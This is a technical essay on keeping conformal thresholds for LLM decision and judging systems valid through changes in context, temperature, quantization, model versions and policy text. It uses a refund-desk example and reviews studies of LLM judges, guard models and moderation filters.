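Even when a system's instructions stay the same, the model can receive new context with each case, such as a retrieved document, the earlier part of a conversation or a note from another AI agent. Hu and Su tested the effect of messages from other agents in the experiment where they counted threshold crossings. They calibrated their four models, which have 7 to 9 billion parameters, on questions that each model answered alone. Then they put an invented conversation before the same questions, in which other agents all gave the same wrong answer. Coverage fell from 90% to 73.9% on average over three runs.

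Coverage rose to about 94% when the other agents' answers were mixed or all correct, so added context is not always harmful. The loss in coverage also depended on the target. It was 8.6 percentage points at a 95% target and disappeared at 99%, because the threshold was then so loose that the sets excluded almost nothing.

The experiment made every other agent wrong on every question, so the 74% applies only to such cases. If they made up a tenth of all cases and coverage stayed at 90% on the rest, overall coverage would be about 88%. But real agents would probably agree on a wrong answer most often on hard questions, where the model's own score is already close to the threshold, so the invented conversations may understate the loss of coverage in those cases.

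An operator can avoid this mismatch by calibrating with the same kind of context the model will have in deployment. Suppose the refund desk's model reads a note from a fraud-screening agent with each claim. If the calibration claims include notes that the same agent produced in the same way, the note is part of the case, and the calibration claims can be exchangeable with later ones.

### Temperature and quantization

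Some changes leave every word the model reads untouched. Temperature is a number T that divides the logits before the model turns them into probabilities:

p(i) = exp(ℓᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(ℓⱼ/T).

A low temperature concentrates probability on the likeliest answers, and a high one spreads it more evenly. Quantization stores a model's numbers with fewer bits, which saves memory and often time, but the rounding slightly alters the logits. Doula and Mühlhäuser point out that operators change these settings for reasons unrelated to the data, such as fitting a model into less memory or serving more users, and that temperature can also vary with a system default or a user setting.

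Temperature affects the score only if the system applies it before computing the score. A desk that always scores from the raw logits can vary the temperature the model uses to write letters to customers without changing any score. If a system instead asks the same question repeatedly and counts the answers, as in Mouzouni's certification procedure, temperature can change the score because it changes how often each answer comes up.

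Doula and Mühlhäuser ran eight small open models, with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, on four benchmarks. MMLU-Pro contains academic questions with up to ten choices, CommonsenseQA contains everyday questions with five, DBPedia-14 involves sorting texts into 14 categories, and MobileActions involves choosing a function on a phone. They combined three number formats (16-bit, 8-bit and 4-bit nf4) with four temperatures (0.5, 1.0, 1.5 and 2.0), for twelve settings. Apart from rounding, the model weights stayed the same, as did the prompt and candidate answers. The score was one minus the answer's probability, as in the refund desk example, and the coverage target was 90%.

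For the main comparison, they fixed the deployed setting at nf4 and temperature 0.5. They computed one threshold under that setting and one under each of the eleven others, then measured coverage with each threshold. The figures below are averages over the eight models and three random splits. The last column uses each model's worst mismatched threshold.

| Benchmark | Calibration / test cases | Coverage, matched | Coverage, average mismatch | Coverage, worst mismatch |
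|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 2,500 / 8,000 | 90.2% | 63.9% | 50.8% |
| CommonsenseQA | 6,000 / 6,000 | 91.2% | 82.7% | 78.9% |
| DBPedia-14 | 8,000 / 50,000 | 90.1% | 86.3% | 82.7% |
| MobileActions | 2,500 / 5,000 | 90.1% | 89.7% | 88.2% |

On MMLU-Pro, every model lost coverage, and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B fell to 44.3% with the worst mismatched threshold. On MobileActions, an operator might not notice the mismatch. The DBPedia-14 average looks moderate only because it combines very different results. With mismatched thresholds, Qwen2.5-3B averaged 79.5% coverage on that dataset and Qwen2.5-7B averaged 94.6%, above the target.

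Doula and Mühlhäuser do not offer a theory that predicts the direction of the effect, but for temperature, a case with two answers explains much of it. Lowering the temperature raises the probability of the answer the model prefers and lowers the other's. At the refund desk, with a threshold of 0.90, the model does not prefer a correct decision that scores just under the threshold, so a lower temperature raises that score above the threshold and coverage falls. With a threshold of 0.30, the model does prefer a correct decision that scores just over the threshold, so a lower temperature brings that score below the threshold and coverage rises. For a 90% target, a threshold below one half means that the model prefers the correct decision at least about 90% of the time. A lower temperature therefore reduces coverage when the model is often wrong and increases it when the model is nearly always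 right.

The sizes of the prediction sets fit this account. On MMLU-Pro, the models needed sets of about 7.1 answers to reach 90% coverage, so they were often wrong. Thresholds set at higher temperatures were too strict on this dataset. On DBPedia-14, Qwen2.5-7B reached 90.8% coverage with an average of 0.92 answers per set. Most of its sets contained only the correct answer, and thresholds set at higher temperatures were too generous.

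The same model fails badly in the other direction. Doula and Mühlhäuser also kept the deployed format at nf4 and took the worst calibration setting for each of the four deployed temperatures. Averaged over those temperatures, Qwen2.5-7B's coverage on DBPedia-14 was 22%. Its sets held 0.22 answers on average, so at least 78% of them were empty. A refund desk with this fault would send most claims to people, and its manager would notice within a day. The MMLU-Pro failure is harder to spot because, with the worst mismatched threshold, sets still held about 2.6 answers on average but left out the correct one about half the time.

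It is less clear how much of the loss comes from quantization. Doula and Mühlhäuser conclude that a mismatch in either temperature or number format can cause failures by itself. However, their averages do not separate the two effects, because they fix only the deployed temperature or format, while the calibration setting ranges over all the other combinations. Nine of the eleven alternatives to any one setting have a different temperature. The losses in the table are therefore not a reliable estimate for an operator who plans only to go from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers.

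Salem and colleagues also varied precision, but calibrated each version at the precision it ran at. The average error rate stayed at or below 7% for all three of their models at 16, 8 and 4 bits, though the share of questions Gemma-3-4B answered fell from 29.4% at 16 bits to 5.8% at 4 bits. These results are evidence that recalibration works after quantization. Salem and colleagues recommend recalibrating whenever the precision changes, but they did not test a threshold set at one precision on a model running at another.

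The pattern in the study by Doula and Mühlhäuser persisted at error budgets of 5%, 20% and 30%, and with two other ways of computing the score. However, they chose tasks with fixed lists of answers so that they could compare scores directly across settings, and free-form text may behave differently. The models are small by current standards, and the results don't show whether larger ones would lose more or less coverage. The averages also depend on the chosen grid, and would probably have been milder without temperature 2.0, which flattens probabilities heavily.

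### Taking the largest threshold

An operator who knows which settings may be used can prepare for all of them. Doula and Mühlhäuser test a simple method that computes a separate threshold q̂_c for each setting c and deploys the largest.

If the system runs under setting c, the threshold q̂_c gives coverage of at least 1 − α. The largest threshold across the listed settings is at least as high as q̂_c, so it keeps every answer that q̂_c would keep, and its coverage cannot be lower. This holds for every listed setting, so nobody has to know which one is in use when a case arrives.

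The operator can use the same labelled claims for every setting by rescoring them under each one. The guarantee still holds if the operator keeps the largest of five thresholds, because the argument above compares that threshold with each of the five separately and does not depend on how it was picked. Keeping the best-looking of five prompts would invalidate the guarantee. The proof does assume that the claims arriving under a setting resemble the calibration claims. If the shop switches to a 4-bit model only during the holiday rush, and holiday claims are different, the largest threshold does not correct for the difference.

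This method can sharply reduce the share of claims that are automated. The useless model from the first section has a threshold of 0.90 at temperature 1. At temperature 0.5, the odds at that threshold rise from 9 to 1 to 81 to 1, so restoring 90% coverage requires a threshold of 81/82, or about 0.988. An operator who expects both temperatures must use 0.988 throughout. At temperature 1, coverage is then 98.8%, but the desk keeps both decisions on almost every claim and automates only 2.4%, down from 20%.

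In the experiments, how much the largest threshold enlarged the sets depended on the setting in use. With nf4 at temperature 0.5, the average MMLU-Pro set grew from 7.1 answers to only 7.5, because a low temperature already required a high threshold on that benchmark. Averaged over the four deployed temperatures, sets grew from 7.1 answers to 8.9 on MMLU-Pro and from 2.0 to 3.8 on CommonsenseQA, with coverage of 97% to 98%. For Gemma-2-2B on DBPedia-14, they grew from 3.5 categories to 12.0 out of 14, which gives a user very little information.

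Pooling takes less effort. The operator mixes calibration cases from all the settings and computes one threshold, which guarantees coverage on average if the settings occur in the same proportions later. On MMLU-Pro, the pooled threshold gave coverage of 89.7% averaged over the deployed temperatures under nf4, but only 68.6% at temperature 0.5. Pooling would suit a service that switches among its settings at a steady rate, but the guarantee would not apply if the service moved to one setting and stayed there.

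Doula and Mühlhäuser also tried inferring the plausible settings from the model's probabilities on each case and using the largest threshold among them. This uses half the error budget to identify the setting. With nf4 at temperature 0.5, its MMLU-Pro sets were larger than the plain method's, 8.6 answers against 7.5. On DBPedia-14, its sets were smaller, 3.4 against 4.4 when averaged over the deployed temperatures.

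A higher threshold protects coverage, but it does not protect against every kind of error. Suppose one prompt calls for a threshold of 0.30 and another for 0.55. If the possible decisions on a claim score 0.40 and 0.60, the prediction set is empty at 0.30 and the claim goes to a person. At 0.55, the set contains one decision, which the desk carries out even if it is wrong. In a system like that of Salem and colleagues, where the threshold determines whether the model answers at all, the largest threshold lets the model answer most often. Using the smallest would make it answer less often but would not guarantee a low error rate, because the remaining answers may not be more accurate.

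The guarantee also covers only the settings on the list. If a new setting needs a threshold above the largest one prepared, coverage falls below target, and the proof does not bound the shortfall. In the example with the useless model, an operator who prepared for temperatures 1 and 0.5 and then ran at 0.25 would have 75% coverage.

With two possible answers, the required threshold moves in one direction as the temperature rises, so preparing for the lowest and highest temperatures also covers those in between. This can fail with more than two answers, and Doula and Mühlhäuser note that their grid does not address continuous temperatures. Prompts have no lowest and highest value, so thresholds for two wordings guarantee nothing about a third, even if it differs from one of them by a single sentence.

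An earlier method is limited in the same way. In *Prompt Risk Control*, Zollo, Morrill and colleagues (2024) start from a list of candidate prompts, such as the 25 made by combining five instructions with five worked examples. They use one validation sample to compute an upper bound on each prompt's risk, and return the prompts whose bound is below a set limit. With a chosen probability, such as 95%, every returned prompt meets the limit. An operator can then switch among these prompts without recalibrating, as long as incoming cases still follow the distribution of the validation sample. A prompt outside the original list has no bound until someone tests it. Zollo and colleagues add that the method works with a proprietary model accessed through an API only if nobody changes the model without the operator's knowledge.

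## Replacing the scoring model or the model it judges

Changing the model can invalidate a threshold even if the operator keeps every prompt and setting the same. At the refund desk so far, a single model reads each claim and produces the scores. Many deployed systems instead use an answering model, which writes a reply or a piece of code, for example, and a scoring model, often called a judge, which rates it. If the operator replaces the judge, the same material gets different scores. Replacing only the answering model changes the material being scored, and the judge's ratings may then be a worse guide to quality than they were when the operator set the threshold.

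### The same cases, scored by a new model

Replacing the scoring model is a scoring change, like editing the prompt, so the shop can recalibrate by rescoring its old labelled claims with the new model. If it keeps the old threshold instead, it is assuming that a given score means the same thing from both models.

A reliability figure certified for one model often doesn't apply to its replacement. Mouzouni's certification procedure, in which one model supplies both the answers and the scores, gave GPT-4.1 a reliability of 94.6% on grade-school mathematics, but only 89.8% for the smaller GPT-4.1 nano. A company that switched to the cheaper model but kept quoting the old figure would be claiming about 5% errors when the new figure allows for about 10%.

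Judges also differ in how well their confidence predicts correctness. In *Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) asked several models to pick the summary that people had preferred, and checked whether a stricter confidence cut-off led to better agreement with people. They compared 20 cut-offs in pairs and counted how often the stricter one had lower agreement. With five summaries to choose from, this happened in 21% of pairs for Llama-3-8B, 14% for Qwen2.5-72B and 11% for GPT-OSS-120B. With twenty summaries, the figures were 43%, 34% and 30%. A figure of 50% would mean that confidence was useless for ordering the cases. A cut-off that separates good picks from bad ones for one of these judges may do so much less well for another.

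Replacing a judge model with a newer one can change ratings only modestly on average. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) compared Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro with Gemini 3.5 Flash on fixed items that people had already rated, so no change in the judged product could affect the result. The newer judge was more lenient by 0.03 to 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1, both for general assistant answers and for summaries. Suppose a shop automatically sends replies that the judge rates at least 0.80, and 2% of all replies fall in each 0.01 interval just below that threshold. A uniform shift of this size would release another 6% to 14% of all replies. But the shift may not be uniform, and an average over all items doesn't show how far ratings near 0.80 moved.

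The largest score changes come from a very small sample. Zhu, in *Prompt-Level Drift as an Operational Monitoring Problem*, had ChatGPT score the same eight preserved outputs from Google's Gemini under three versions of the judge. The mean score rose from 0.0 under the earliest version to 8.0 and then 10.0 out of 10. All eight outputs failed a check for a required three-part structure under the earliest version, and none failed it under the two later ones. Any pass mark above 0 and below 8 would probably have rejected the whole batch under the earliest version and accepted most or all of it under the later ones.

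These figures show that scores can shift across the entire scale with no change in the outputs, and the eight structure verdicts changed too consistently for random variation in the judge's replies to be a likely cause. But eight outputs, from one judge in one test condition, are far too few to estimate how large such shifts usually are. A "judge version" in Zhu's study is also a version of the judge's instructions, so the figures do not show the effect of replacing the judge model. Zhu recommends fixing the judge's version and never pooling scores from different versions.

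### Why a more accurate model can still break the threshold

Coverage depends on how badly the correct answer scores on the cases that are hard for the model, so a replacement can lower coverage even if it ranks the correct answer first more often.

Suppose the refund desk's old model scores claims in three ways. On 80% of them, the correct decision scores 0.10 and the wrong one 0.90. On 12%, the model slightly favors the wrong decision, which scores 0.40 while the correct one scores 0.60. On the remaining 8%, it strongly favors the wrong decision, and the correct one scores 0.90. With a large calibration set and an error budget of 10%, the threshold is 0.60. Both decisions fall within that threshold for claims in the 12% group, so those claims go to a person.

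The new model has high confidence in every decision. It gets 88% of claims right, with a score of 0.02 for the correct decision, and 12% wrong, with a score of 0.98 for the correct decision. Of the claims on which the old model had low confidence, the new model gets two thirds right and one third wrong.

| At the old threshold of 0.60 | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Claims on which the model prefers the correct decision | 80% | 88% |
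| Coverage | 92% | 88% |
| Claims sent to a person | 12% | 0% |
| Claims decided automatically and wrongly | 8% | 12% |

The more accurate model makes 50% more wrong decisions than the old one, because the old model's low confidence on its weakest cases had sent them to people. Recalibration restores coverage, but the new threshold for a 10% error budget is 0.98. At that threshold both decisions pass on every claim, so people have to handle all of them. A company that compared the two models on accuracy alone would choose the one that can't automate any claims at this error budget.

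Improving a model's scores can make an old cut-off wrong. In *Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model*, Kivlichan announced that the scores from OpenAI's new model for detecting harmful content "now more accurately represent the probability" of a policy violation. This makes it easier to choose a new cut-off. But if a score of 0.70 meant a 40% chance of a violation on the old scale and means a 70% chance on the new one, a site that keeps its cut-off at 0.70 becomes more permissive. The announcement does not say whether this happened to any customer.

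### An unchanged judge with new answers to score

Suppose the refund desk now uses an answering model to propose one decision on each claim and write a justification, and a judge to score the proposal. The desk carries out the proposal if its score is at or below a threshold. The shop then replaces the answering model with one that writes longer and more polished justifications. If the judge gives polished justifications lower scores, wrong proposals may now score as low as right ones used to, even though the customers' claims, the correct decisions and the judge have not changed.

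Landesberg and Narayan (2025), in *Causal Judge Evaluation*, call this a transport failure, because what the operator learned about the judge on one system's answers does not carry over to another's. They distinguish it from a shift in the incoming requests, since it can happen even when the requests stay the same. Their method uses a small sample of the old system's answers whose true quality Y is known to learn a function f(S, X) that estimates true quality. S is the judge's score, where higher means better, and X is other facts about the case. They recommend including answer length in X, since judges tend to favour long answers whatever their quality.

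For a new answering system, the test is whether the estimates are still right on average:

E[Y − f(S, X)] = 0,

where the average is over the new system's answers. The difference Y − f(S, X) is called the residual. Its mean is the new system's true average quality minus the average that the calibrated judge reports, so a mean of zero is the same thing as an unbiased estimate. To run the test, an operator labels a sample of the new system's answers, subtracts the estimate from each label and checks whether the mean differs from zero by more than chance would explain. Landesberg and Narayan suggest 50 to 200 labels for each new system.

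They tried this on 4,961 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a website where people talk to anonymous language models. The base system was Llama 3.3 70B, and GPT-4.1 nano was the judge. Four other systems answered the same prompts:

- The same model and prompt with a different random seed passed the test.
- The same model with a modified system prompt passed.
- The much larger Llama 3.1 405B passed.
- A system set up to give deliberately poor and confusing answers failed, with a mean residual of −0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1. The calibrated judge was overrating it by almost a third of the scale.

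This is mildly good news for operators, because an ordinary upgrade within one model family did not break the calibration, and the system that did break it is one that nobody would deploy. The "true" quality scores came from GPT-5 rather than from people, so the test could not detect a bias that GPT-5 shares with GPT-4.1 nano, a model from the same company.

A second experiment, on short programming problems graded by automated tests, produced a less contrived failure. When GPT-4o mini judged its own code, the mean residual was −0.065, a result unlikely to arise by chance (p = 0.006). Landesberg and Narayan attribute such failures to a model's tendency to favor its own output. An operator who upgrades the answering model to the one already used as the judge therefore creates this problem without changing the judge.

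### What a mean of zero leaves open

Landesberg and Narayan note that their test does not rule out errors within subgroups or at the extremes of the score range, and a threshold usually lies near an extreme. Suppose the desk automates a proposal when the calibrated judge gives it at least a 90% chance of being right. Half of all proposals get an estimate of 95% and the other half 55%, and both figures are accurate with the old answering model. With the new one, the top half are right only 85% of the time and the bottom half 65%. These ten-point errors cancel, so the mean residual is zero and the system passes the test. But the automated decisions are now wrong 15% of the time, up from 5%. Landesberg and Narayan suggest checking the residuals separately in each tenth of the score range when such cancellation would be a problem. This divides the labels among ten groups, so each group's mean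 is much less precise.

The suggested sample sizes are also too small to reliably detect some changes an operator may care about. If the judge's estimate is 90% for every proposal and the true figure has fallen to 85%, a test at the usual 5% level misses the fall about seven times in ten with 100 labels and about half the time with 200. An error of 0.31 is easy to detect with either sample size.

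Landesberg and Narayan also tested whether an operator could avoid new labels by weighting each old answer by how much more likely the new model is to write it, as with old claims after a change in traffic mix. For the three systems that differed from the base, the weights were so uneven that the sample carried less information than an equally weighted sample 1% of its size. For the identical system with a new seed, every weight should have been equal, but the figure was still only 26%. Smoothing raised these figures above 80%, but the resulting estimates put pairs of systems in the right order only 47% of the time, slightly worse than chance.

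The underlying problem is that the old system rarely writes answers typical of the new one, and weighting cannot recover answers that are missing from the log. Landesberg and Narayan found that when the systems differed, only 19% to 49% of the base system's answers fell within the range containing 90% of the new system's answers. When they generated fresh answers with each system and scored them with the calibrated judge, they ordered 94% of pairs correctly. These experiments estimated average quality rather than thresholds, but a weighted threshold would need the same weights.

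Fresh answers are easy to generate, but whether they need fresh labels depends on the task. At the refund desk, the shop can run the new answering model on old claims and compare its proposals with the correct decisions already on file. If the model writes free-form replies to customers, the old labels apply only to the old replies, so someone has to read and label the new ones.

### A predictor tested on ten coding agents

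The Chatbot Arena experiment involved few realistic replacements. *Testing-Driven Reliability Audit of Trajectory-Based Early Outcome Prediction for LLM Agents* (Cao, 2026) covers more of them, with a different kind of scorer. Coding agents are AI systems that work through a programming task in many steps, and long runs are expensive. Cao audited a predictor that reads a coding agent's run as it unfolds and stops the run once it is at least 95% confident that the run will succeed, or that it will fail.

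The data were 4,989 runs by agents built on ten models, all attempting the same 500 software problems from the SWE-bench Verified benchmark. For each model, Cao trained and calibrated the predictor on runs from the other nine, then applied it unchanged to that model's runs. Because the problems were the same, a gap between the predictor's confidence and the held-out model's results mostly reflects the change of model.

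| | Calls of success | Calls of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Number of calls | 2,465 | 357 |
| Average confidence | 96.6% | 96.1% |
| Share that were right | 94.6% | 85.4% |
| Calibration gap | 1.9 points | 10.6 points |

On average, the predictor's confidence remained largely reliable on unseen models when it predicted success, but not when it predicted failure. In both cases, results differed greatly between models. Success predictions for GPT-5 mini were right only 78.3% of the time. That model accounts for about a tenth of all success predictions but nearly two fifths of the wrong ones. The large gap for failure predictions comes mostly from Gemini 3 Pro. All of that model's recorded runs succeeded, but the predictor predicted failure for 25 of them. Without those 25 predictions, the gap would be about four points.

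Part of any such gap may arise because a new model succeeds more or less often than the models in the training data. Cao corrected for this by adjusting each confidence to the new model's actual success rate, which an operator would not know in advance. After the correction and every further check, gaps of about 14 points remained for success calls on GPT-5 mini and 11 points for failure calls on Claude Opus 4.6. The corrected gap for GPT-5 mini grew from 11 to 17 points when the confidence required for a stop was raised from 90% to 97.5%.

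Cao also trained predictors with two models held out, so that one fixed predictor could be compared on both. The typical difference between the two models' gaps was 1.8 points for success calls, over all 45 pairs, and 3.9 points for failure calls, over the 35 pairs with enough data. Both were below the five-point threshold that Cao had set in advance for a broad problem. The two large errors kept their direction in every usable pairing, nine for the first and eight for the second. Each error's pairings reuse the same agent's runs with slightly different training data, so they show that the choice of training models was not responsible, but they don't count as independent confirmations of the error.

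Results on a second benchmark, TerminalBench, neither confirm nor rule out either error. The predictor made no success calls for GPT-5 mini. For Claude Opus 4.6, it made 45 failure calls with a corrected gap of six points, but the uncertainty ran from 11 points in one direction to 26 in the other. Cao therefore limits the finding to the first benchmark and does not offer a cause.

The predictor's 95% is a calibrated probability rather than a conformal threshold, so the audit did not measure coverage. It still suggests that most replacements may do little harm while a few may do a lot, and an operator can't tell from an average over past replacements which kind the next one will be. The audit may also understate the risk in practice, because Cao's predictor had learned from at least eight different models, whereas an operator who calibrates on the output of the current model has data from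 only one.

### Models that change behind the same name

A company chooses to make all these replacements, but if it rents a model over the internet, the provider may also replace the model for it. Providers often offer an alias, a stable name that points to whichever version is current, alongside dated names for particular versions. Code that requests the alias keeps working after an upgrade, which is convenient for programmers, but a threshold calibrated on the old version may no longer be valid.

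OpenAI's content-moderation service gives a text or image a score between 0 and 1 for each category of harm, and customers can set their own cut-offs. OpenAI's *Moderation* guide uses the alias omni-moderation-latest in its examples and says that the company plans to upgrade the underlying model continuously, so customers' rules that rely on the scores "may need recalibration over time". In one of the guide's examples, a frame from a war film scores 0.86 for violence. A website that blocks images scoring 0.85 or higher would block it. If an upgrade lowered the score to 0.84, the website would show the frame, even though neither the image nor the website's code had changed.

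The announcement of that model had said that its scores would be "significantly more consistent across future moderation models". The two statements are compatible, since scores can be more consistent than before and still change enough to matter near a cut-off. Neither statement quantifies how far scores might move, so a customer cannot use them to bound the loss of coverage.

Customers who request a model by a dated name can decide when to move to a newer version, instead of having the model replaced without notice, so they can recalibrate before switching. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) describes one such version, available through the same service.

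A dated model name may not fix everything that affects the output, because providers can also change the software and hardware that run the model. There is little direct evidence of this. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) describes a small manual check in which code written by Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 passed every test one day and failed a security test the next. The paper suggests a silent change in infrastructure as the reason. But language models often give different answers to the same request, so a single failure isn't enough to tell ordinary variation from a change on the provider's side. That takes repeated probes, which a later section describes.

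Customers who use an alias may not be able to tell afterwards when their model changed. In the sample response in OpenAI's moderation guide, the model field contains only omni-moderation-latest. A log of such responses would show the same model name before and after an upgrade, so a company that found its coverage had fallen could not tell from the log which past decisions came from the model it had calibrated.

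## Changed policy text

Unlike editing a prompt or replacing a model, rewriting the policy text can change which decision on a claim is correct. A claim that should be approved under the old policy may have to be denied under the new one, and its label in the calibration set is then wrong for the new system.

### A shorter refund window

Suppose the shop shortens its return window from 30 days to 14. About 9% of its claims arrive between day 15 and day 30. The old policy already denied a third of these for other reasons, such as damage by the customer. The correct decision therefore changes from "approve" to "deny" on about 6% of all claims.

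Suppose also that the scoring model never sees the policy text, so every prediction set C stays as it was. Let Y₀ be the correct decision under the old rule and Y₁ the correct decision under the new one. If C leaves out Y₁, then either the two decisions are the same and C leaves out Y₀ as well, or the two decisions differ. Hence

P(Y₁ ∉ C) ≤ P(Y₀ ∉ C) + P(Y₁ ≠ Y₀) ≤ 0.10 + 0.06 = 0.16.

If coverage was at least 90% under the old rule, it is therefore at least 84% under the new one. Coverage falls by the full six points if the desk's set was "approve" alone for every claim whose answer changed. If the set contained both decisions, the claim is still covered and still goes to a person. If it contained "deny" alone, a decision that was wrong under the old rule is now correct.

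In the earlier example of 1,000 claims, 500 decisions were automated and 100 were misses. Suppose the correct answer changes for 60 claims, of which 45 have "approve" alone, 10 have both decisions and 5 have "deny" alone. Coverage falls from 90% to 86%, and the share of automated decisions that are wrong rises from 20% to 28%. Among the 60 changed claims, coverage is only 25%. A manager who looks only at overall coverage would not see that the system is wrong on most of the claims the new rule affects.

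### When the model reads the new rule

Many systems put the policy text in the prompt, so a new rule also changes the scores and, with the old threshold, the prediction sets. Let C₀ be a claim's old set and C₁ its new one. The bound then needs another term:

P(Y₁ ∉ C₁) ≤ 0.16 + P(Y₁ ∈ C₀ and Y₁ ∉ C₁).

The added term is the share of claims whose new correct decision was in the old set but is not in the new one. The 6% figure does not limit this share, because the model may change its scores on any claim, including those the new rule does not affect.

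In the example, suppose the model follows the new rule perfectly on the 45 claims that had "approve" alone. Coverage recovers from 86% to 90.5%. But if the shorter window also makes the model stricter about claims from days 10 to 14, and it now wrongly denies 70 that it used to approve, coverage is 83.5%. That is lower than the 84% when the model ignored the new rule.

### How models responded to edited policies

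Hu, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *Jev-Guard*, tested a change much like the shorter refund window. They edited the rules for a small model that checks an AI agent's actions before they take effect, without retraining the model. The test had 30 actions whose correct answer changed under the edited rule and 30 whose correct answer did not. The model has two outputs, one that is either "compliant" or "violation" and one that is either "safe" or "unsafe".

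The first output was right under both versions of the rule for 21 of the 30 changed actions, and right on all 30 unchanged ones. When the limit for keeping data fell from 90 days to 30, it still called all six newly forbidden actions compliant. The second output followed the edit on all 30 changed actions, but it rated as unsafe six permitted actions that kept data for 14 days. So one model had both faults from the refund example, missing a rule change and being too strict on cases the change did not affect. Six cases per rule are too few to estimate the rates reliably, but Hu and colleagues sensibly conclude that tests should cover the affected cases and keep unaffected ones as controls.

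Larger models also respond to a new policy, though not always on the right cases. In *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, Weng, Feng and Xie (2026) asked five language models to judge from records of AI agents at work whether each agent had acted safely. Replacing a strict policy with a lenient one changed between 32% (Claude Haiku 4.5) and 70.5% (DeepSeek-V3.2) of each model's verdicts on 200 records. All but one of the 516 changes across the five models went from "unsafe" to "safe", the direction expected under a lenient policy.

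A verdict can change in the right direction and still be wrong. The 200 records came from a benchmark with separate human labels for a strict and a lenient standard, which Weng and colleagues sampled so that the two labels differed on half the records. If the 200 kept that balance, DeepSeek changed at least 41 verdicts where the two human labels agreed, and Claude left at least 36 unchanged where they differed. Some mismatch is expected because the human labellers and the models used different policy texts. Rewrites that kept the policy's meaning also changed up to 9.1% of verdicts beyond ordinary variation between runs. A revision that tidies the wording of other clauses can therefore change verdicts on claims that no new rule covers.

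Merely adding detail to the policy text may affect decisions less. In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026), two models kept the same decision on 95% and 96% of random posts as the text grew from brief instructions to full explanations.

In *Alignment Inertia*, Barreto, Roesti and Tahaei (2026) asked two open models with seven to eight billion parameters to moderate posts, first without a policy and then with a permissive one that removes only posts that explicitly dehumanise people. They sorted the results by type of content, which makes it possible to separate right changes from wrong ones. The table covers posts that the model removed when it had no policy.

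| Type of post | Correct decision under the permissive policy | Llama-3.1-8B switched to "allow" | Mistral-7B switched to "allow" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | Remove | 23.3% | 55.0% |
| Offensive | Allow | 67.0% | 81.8% |
| Neither | Allow | 74.5% | 88.5% |

Llama kept removing a third of the offensive posts that the policy allows, while Mistral let through more than half of the hate speech that the policy still forbids. The paper's headline measure counts every switched decision as a success, including the wrong ones. Under a strict policy on health claims, it also counts correct decisions as failures. Llama reversed only 10.2% of its decisions to allow a claim, but many of the claims it had allowed were true, and the paper's own labels say that true claims should stay up. Llama's real failure was that it removed only 17.2% of the false claims it had allowed. Since the first round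 had no policy, these figures measure the effect of adding one, and editing an existing policy might have a different effect.

Two papers on other moderation models report similar failures. *PolicyShiftGuard* (2026) finds that existing image filters often recognise risky content but don't reliably follow a changed policy, and *LPG* (2026) reports that changing the rule a text violates can leave a model's verdict unchanged. An operator who has edited a rule therefore can't assume that the sets have stayed the same or that they have changed correctly.

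### Relabelling and rescoring old claims

To restore the guarantee, the shop can apply the new rule to its old claims. Staff relabel every calibration claim that the edit affects, then run all the calibration claims, including those whose labels stay the same, through the model with the new policy text. The shop then computes a new threshold from the scores of the decisions that are correct under the new rule.

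If new claims come from the same source as the old ones, and the new rule determines the correct decision on both, the old claims relabelled under the new rule are exchangeable with the new ones, so the rank argument from the first section applies again.

A valid threshold does not ensure that the model follows the new rule. Suppose the shop has 99 calibration claims and relabels six from "approve" to "deny", but the model still does not see the policy. The old correct decision scored 0.03 on these claims, and the new one scores 0.97. Six scores move from the bottom of the list to the top, so the 90th smallest score, which sets the threshold, is now the one that used to be 96th. Overall coverage returns to 90%, but only because the looser threshold covers about 96% of unchanged claims. It covers none of the changed ones, and the desk keeps approving late returns.

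The shop can prevent this by giving claims from days 15 to 30 their own threshold, like the group thresholds in the first section. If the model doesn't apply the new rule, the group's threshold rises to 0.97 and its claims go to people. The group needs at least nine calibration claims, and a set of 99 claims would contain about that many.

In *CaseLaw*, Lu, Li and colleagues (2026) test relabelling on a much larger scale, though without a conformal guarantee. They collected 50,000 posts from the Chinese social network Xiaohongshu and labelled them for how strongly they set men and women against each other. A policy revision with new exemptions changed the labels of 10,000 posts while their content stayed the same. Their system classifies a post by a vote among the labels of the most similar posts in a library of 40,000 labelled cases, so staff can apply a new policy by correcting the library's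 labels.

Precision is the share of posts given a label that deserve it, and recall is the share of posts deserving a label that get it. Averaged over four risk levels, the relabelled system's precision fell from 84.6% to 82.9% and its recall from 83.9% to 82.8%. A model fine-tuned on labelled posts fell from 77.2% to 65.1% in precision and from 76.6% to 65.6% in recall. Relabelling did better, but part of the gap may reflect how much new information each system received. About 8,000 library cases would have needed new labels if the changes were spread evenly.

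### Finding every claim the edit affects

With a refund window, a computer can find most of the affected claims by date. But suppose the new text counts the 14 days from delivery, while the shop searches by purchase date. A customer who bought a coat 20 days ago and received it 10 days ago is still owed a refund, but the shop would wrongly relabel that claim "deny". If a share ε of the shop's labels are wrong under the new rule, the label-change bound gives coverage of at least 1 − α − ε. With errors on 2% of claims, the guarantee drops from 90% to 88%.

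The shop can check its search by having staff relabel a random sample of the claims it left alone. If none of 150 needs a new label, the 95% Clopper–Pearson upper bound on the share of left-alone claims that need one is just under 2%. The check should look for label changes in both directions, since an edit can turn a denial into an approval as well as an approval into a denial. *SingGuard* (2026), which creates training data by editing safety rules, relabels each example under the edited rule because a wider rule can make a safe example unsafe and a new exemption can make an unsafe one safe.

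The rule's effective date also matters. If the 14-day window applies only to new purchases, the correct decisions stay the same for the first two weeks, because nothing bought under the new rule is more than 14 days old yet. The share of claims whose correct decision changes then rises for about two more weeks until it reaches 6%. A threshold computed from fully relabelled claims would be premature until then.

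### Old decisions in the model's context

Some systems show the model similar past cases along with the policy. After a rule change, the decisions in those cases may no longer be correct. *Precedent Labels and Facts Shift LLM Approval Decisions in Opposite Directions* (Yao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tests how such cases affect rulings on refunds, warranties and similar claims. The researchers kept the written policy fixed and varied the past cases.

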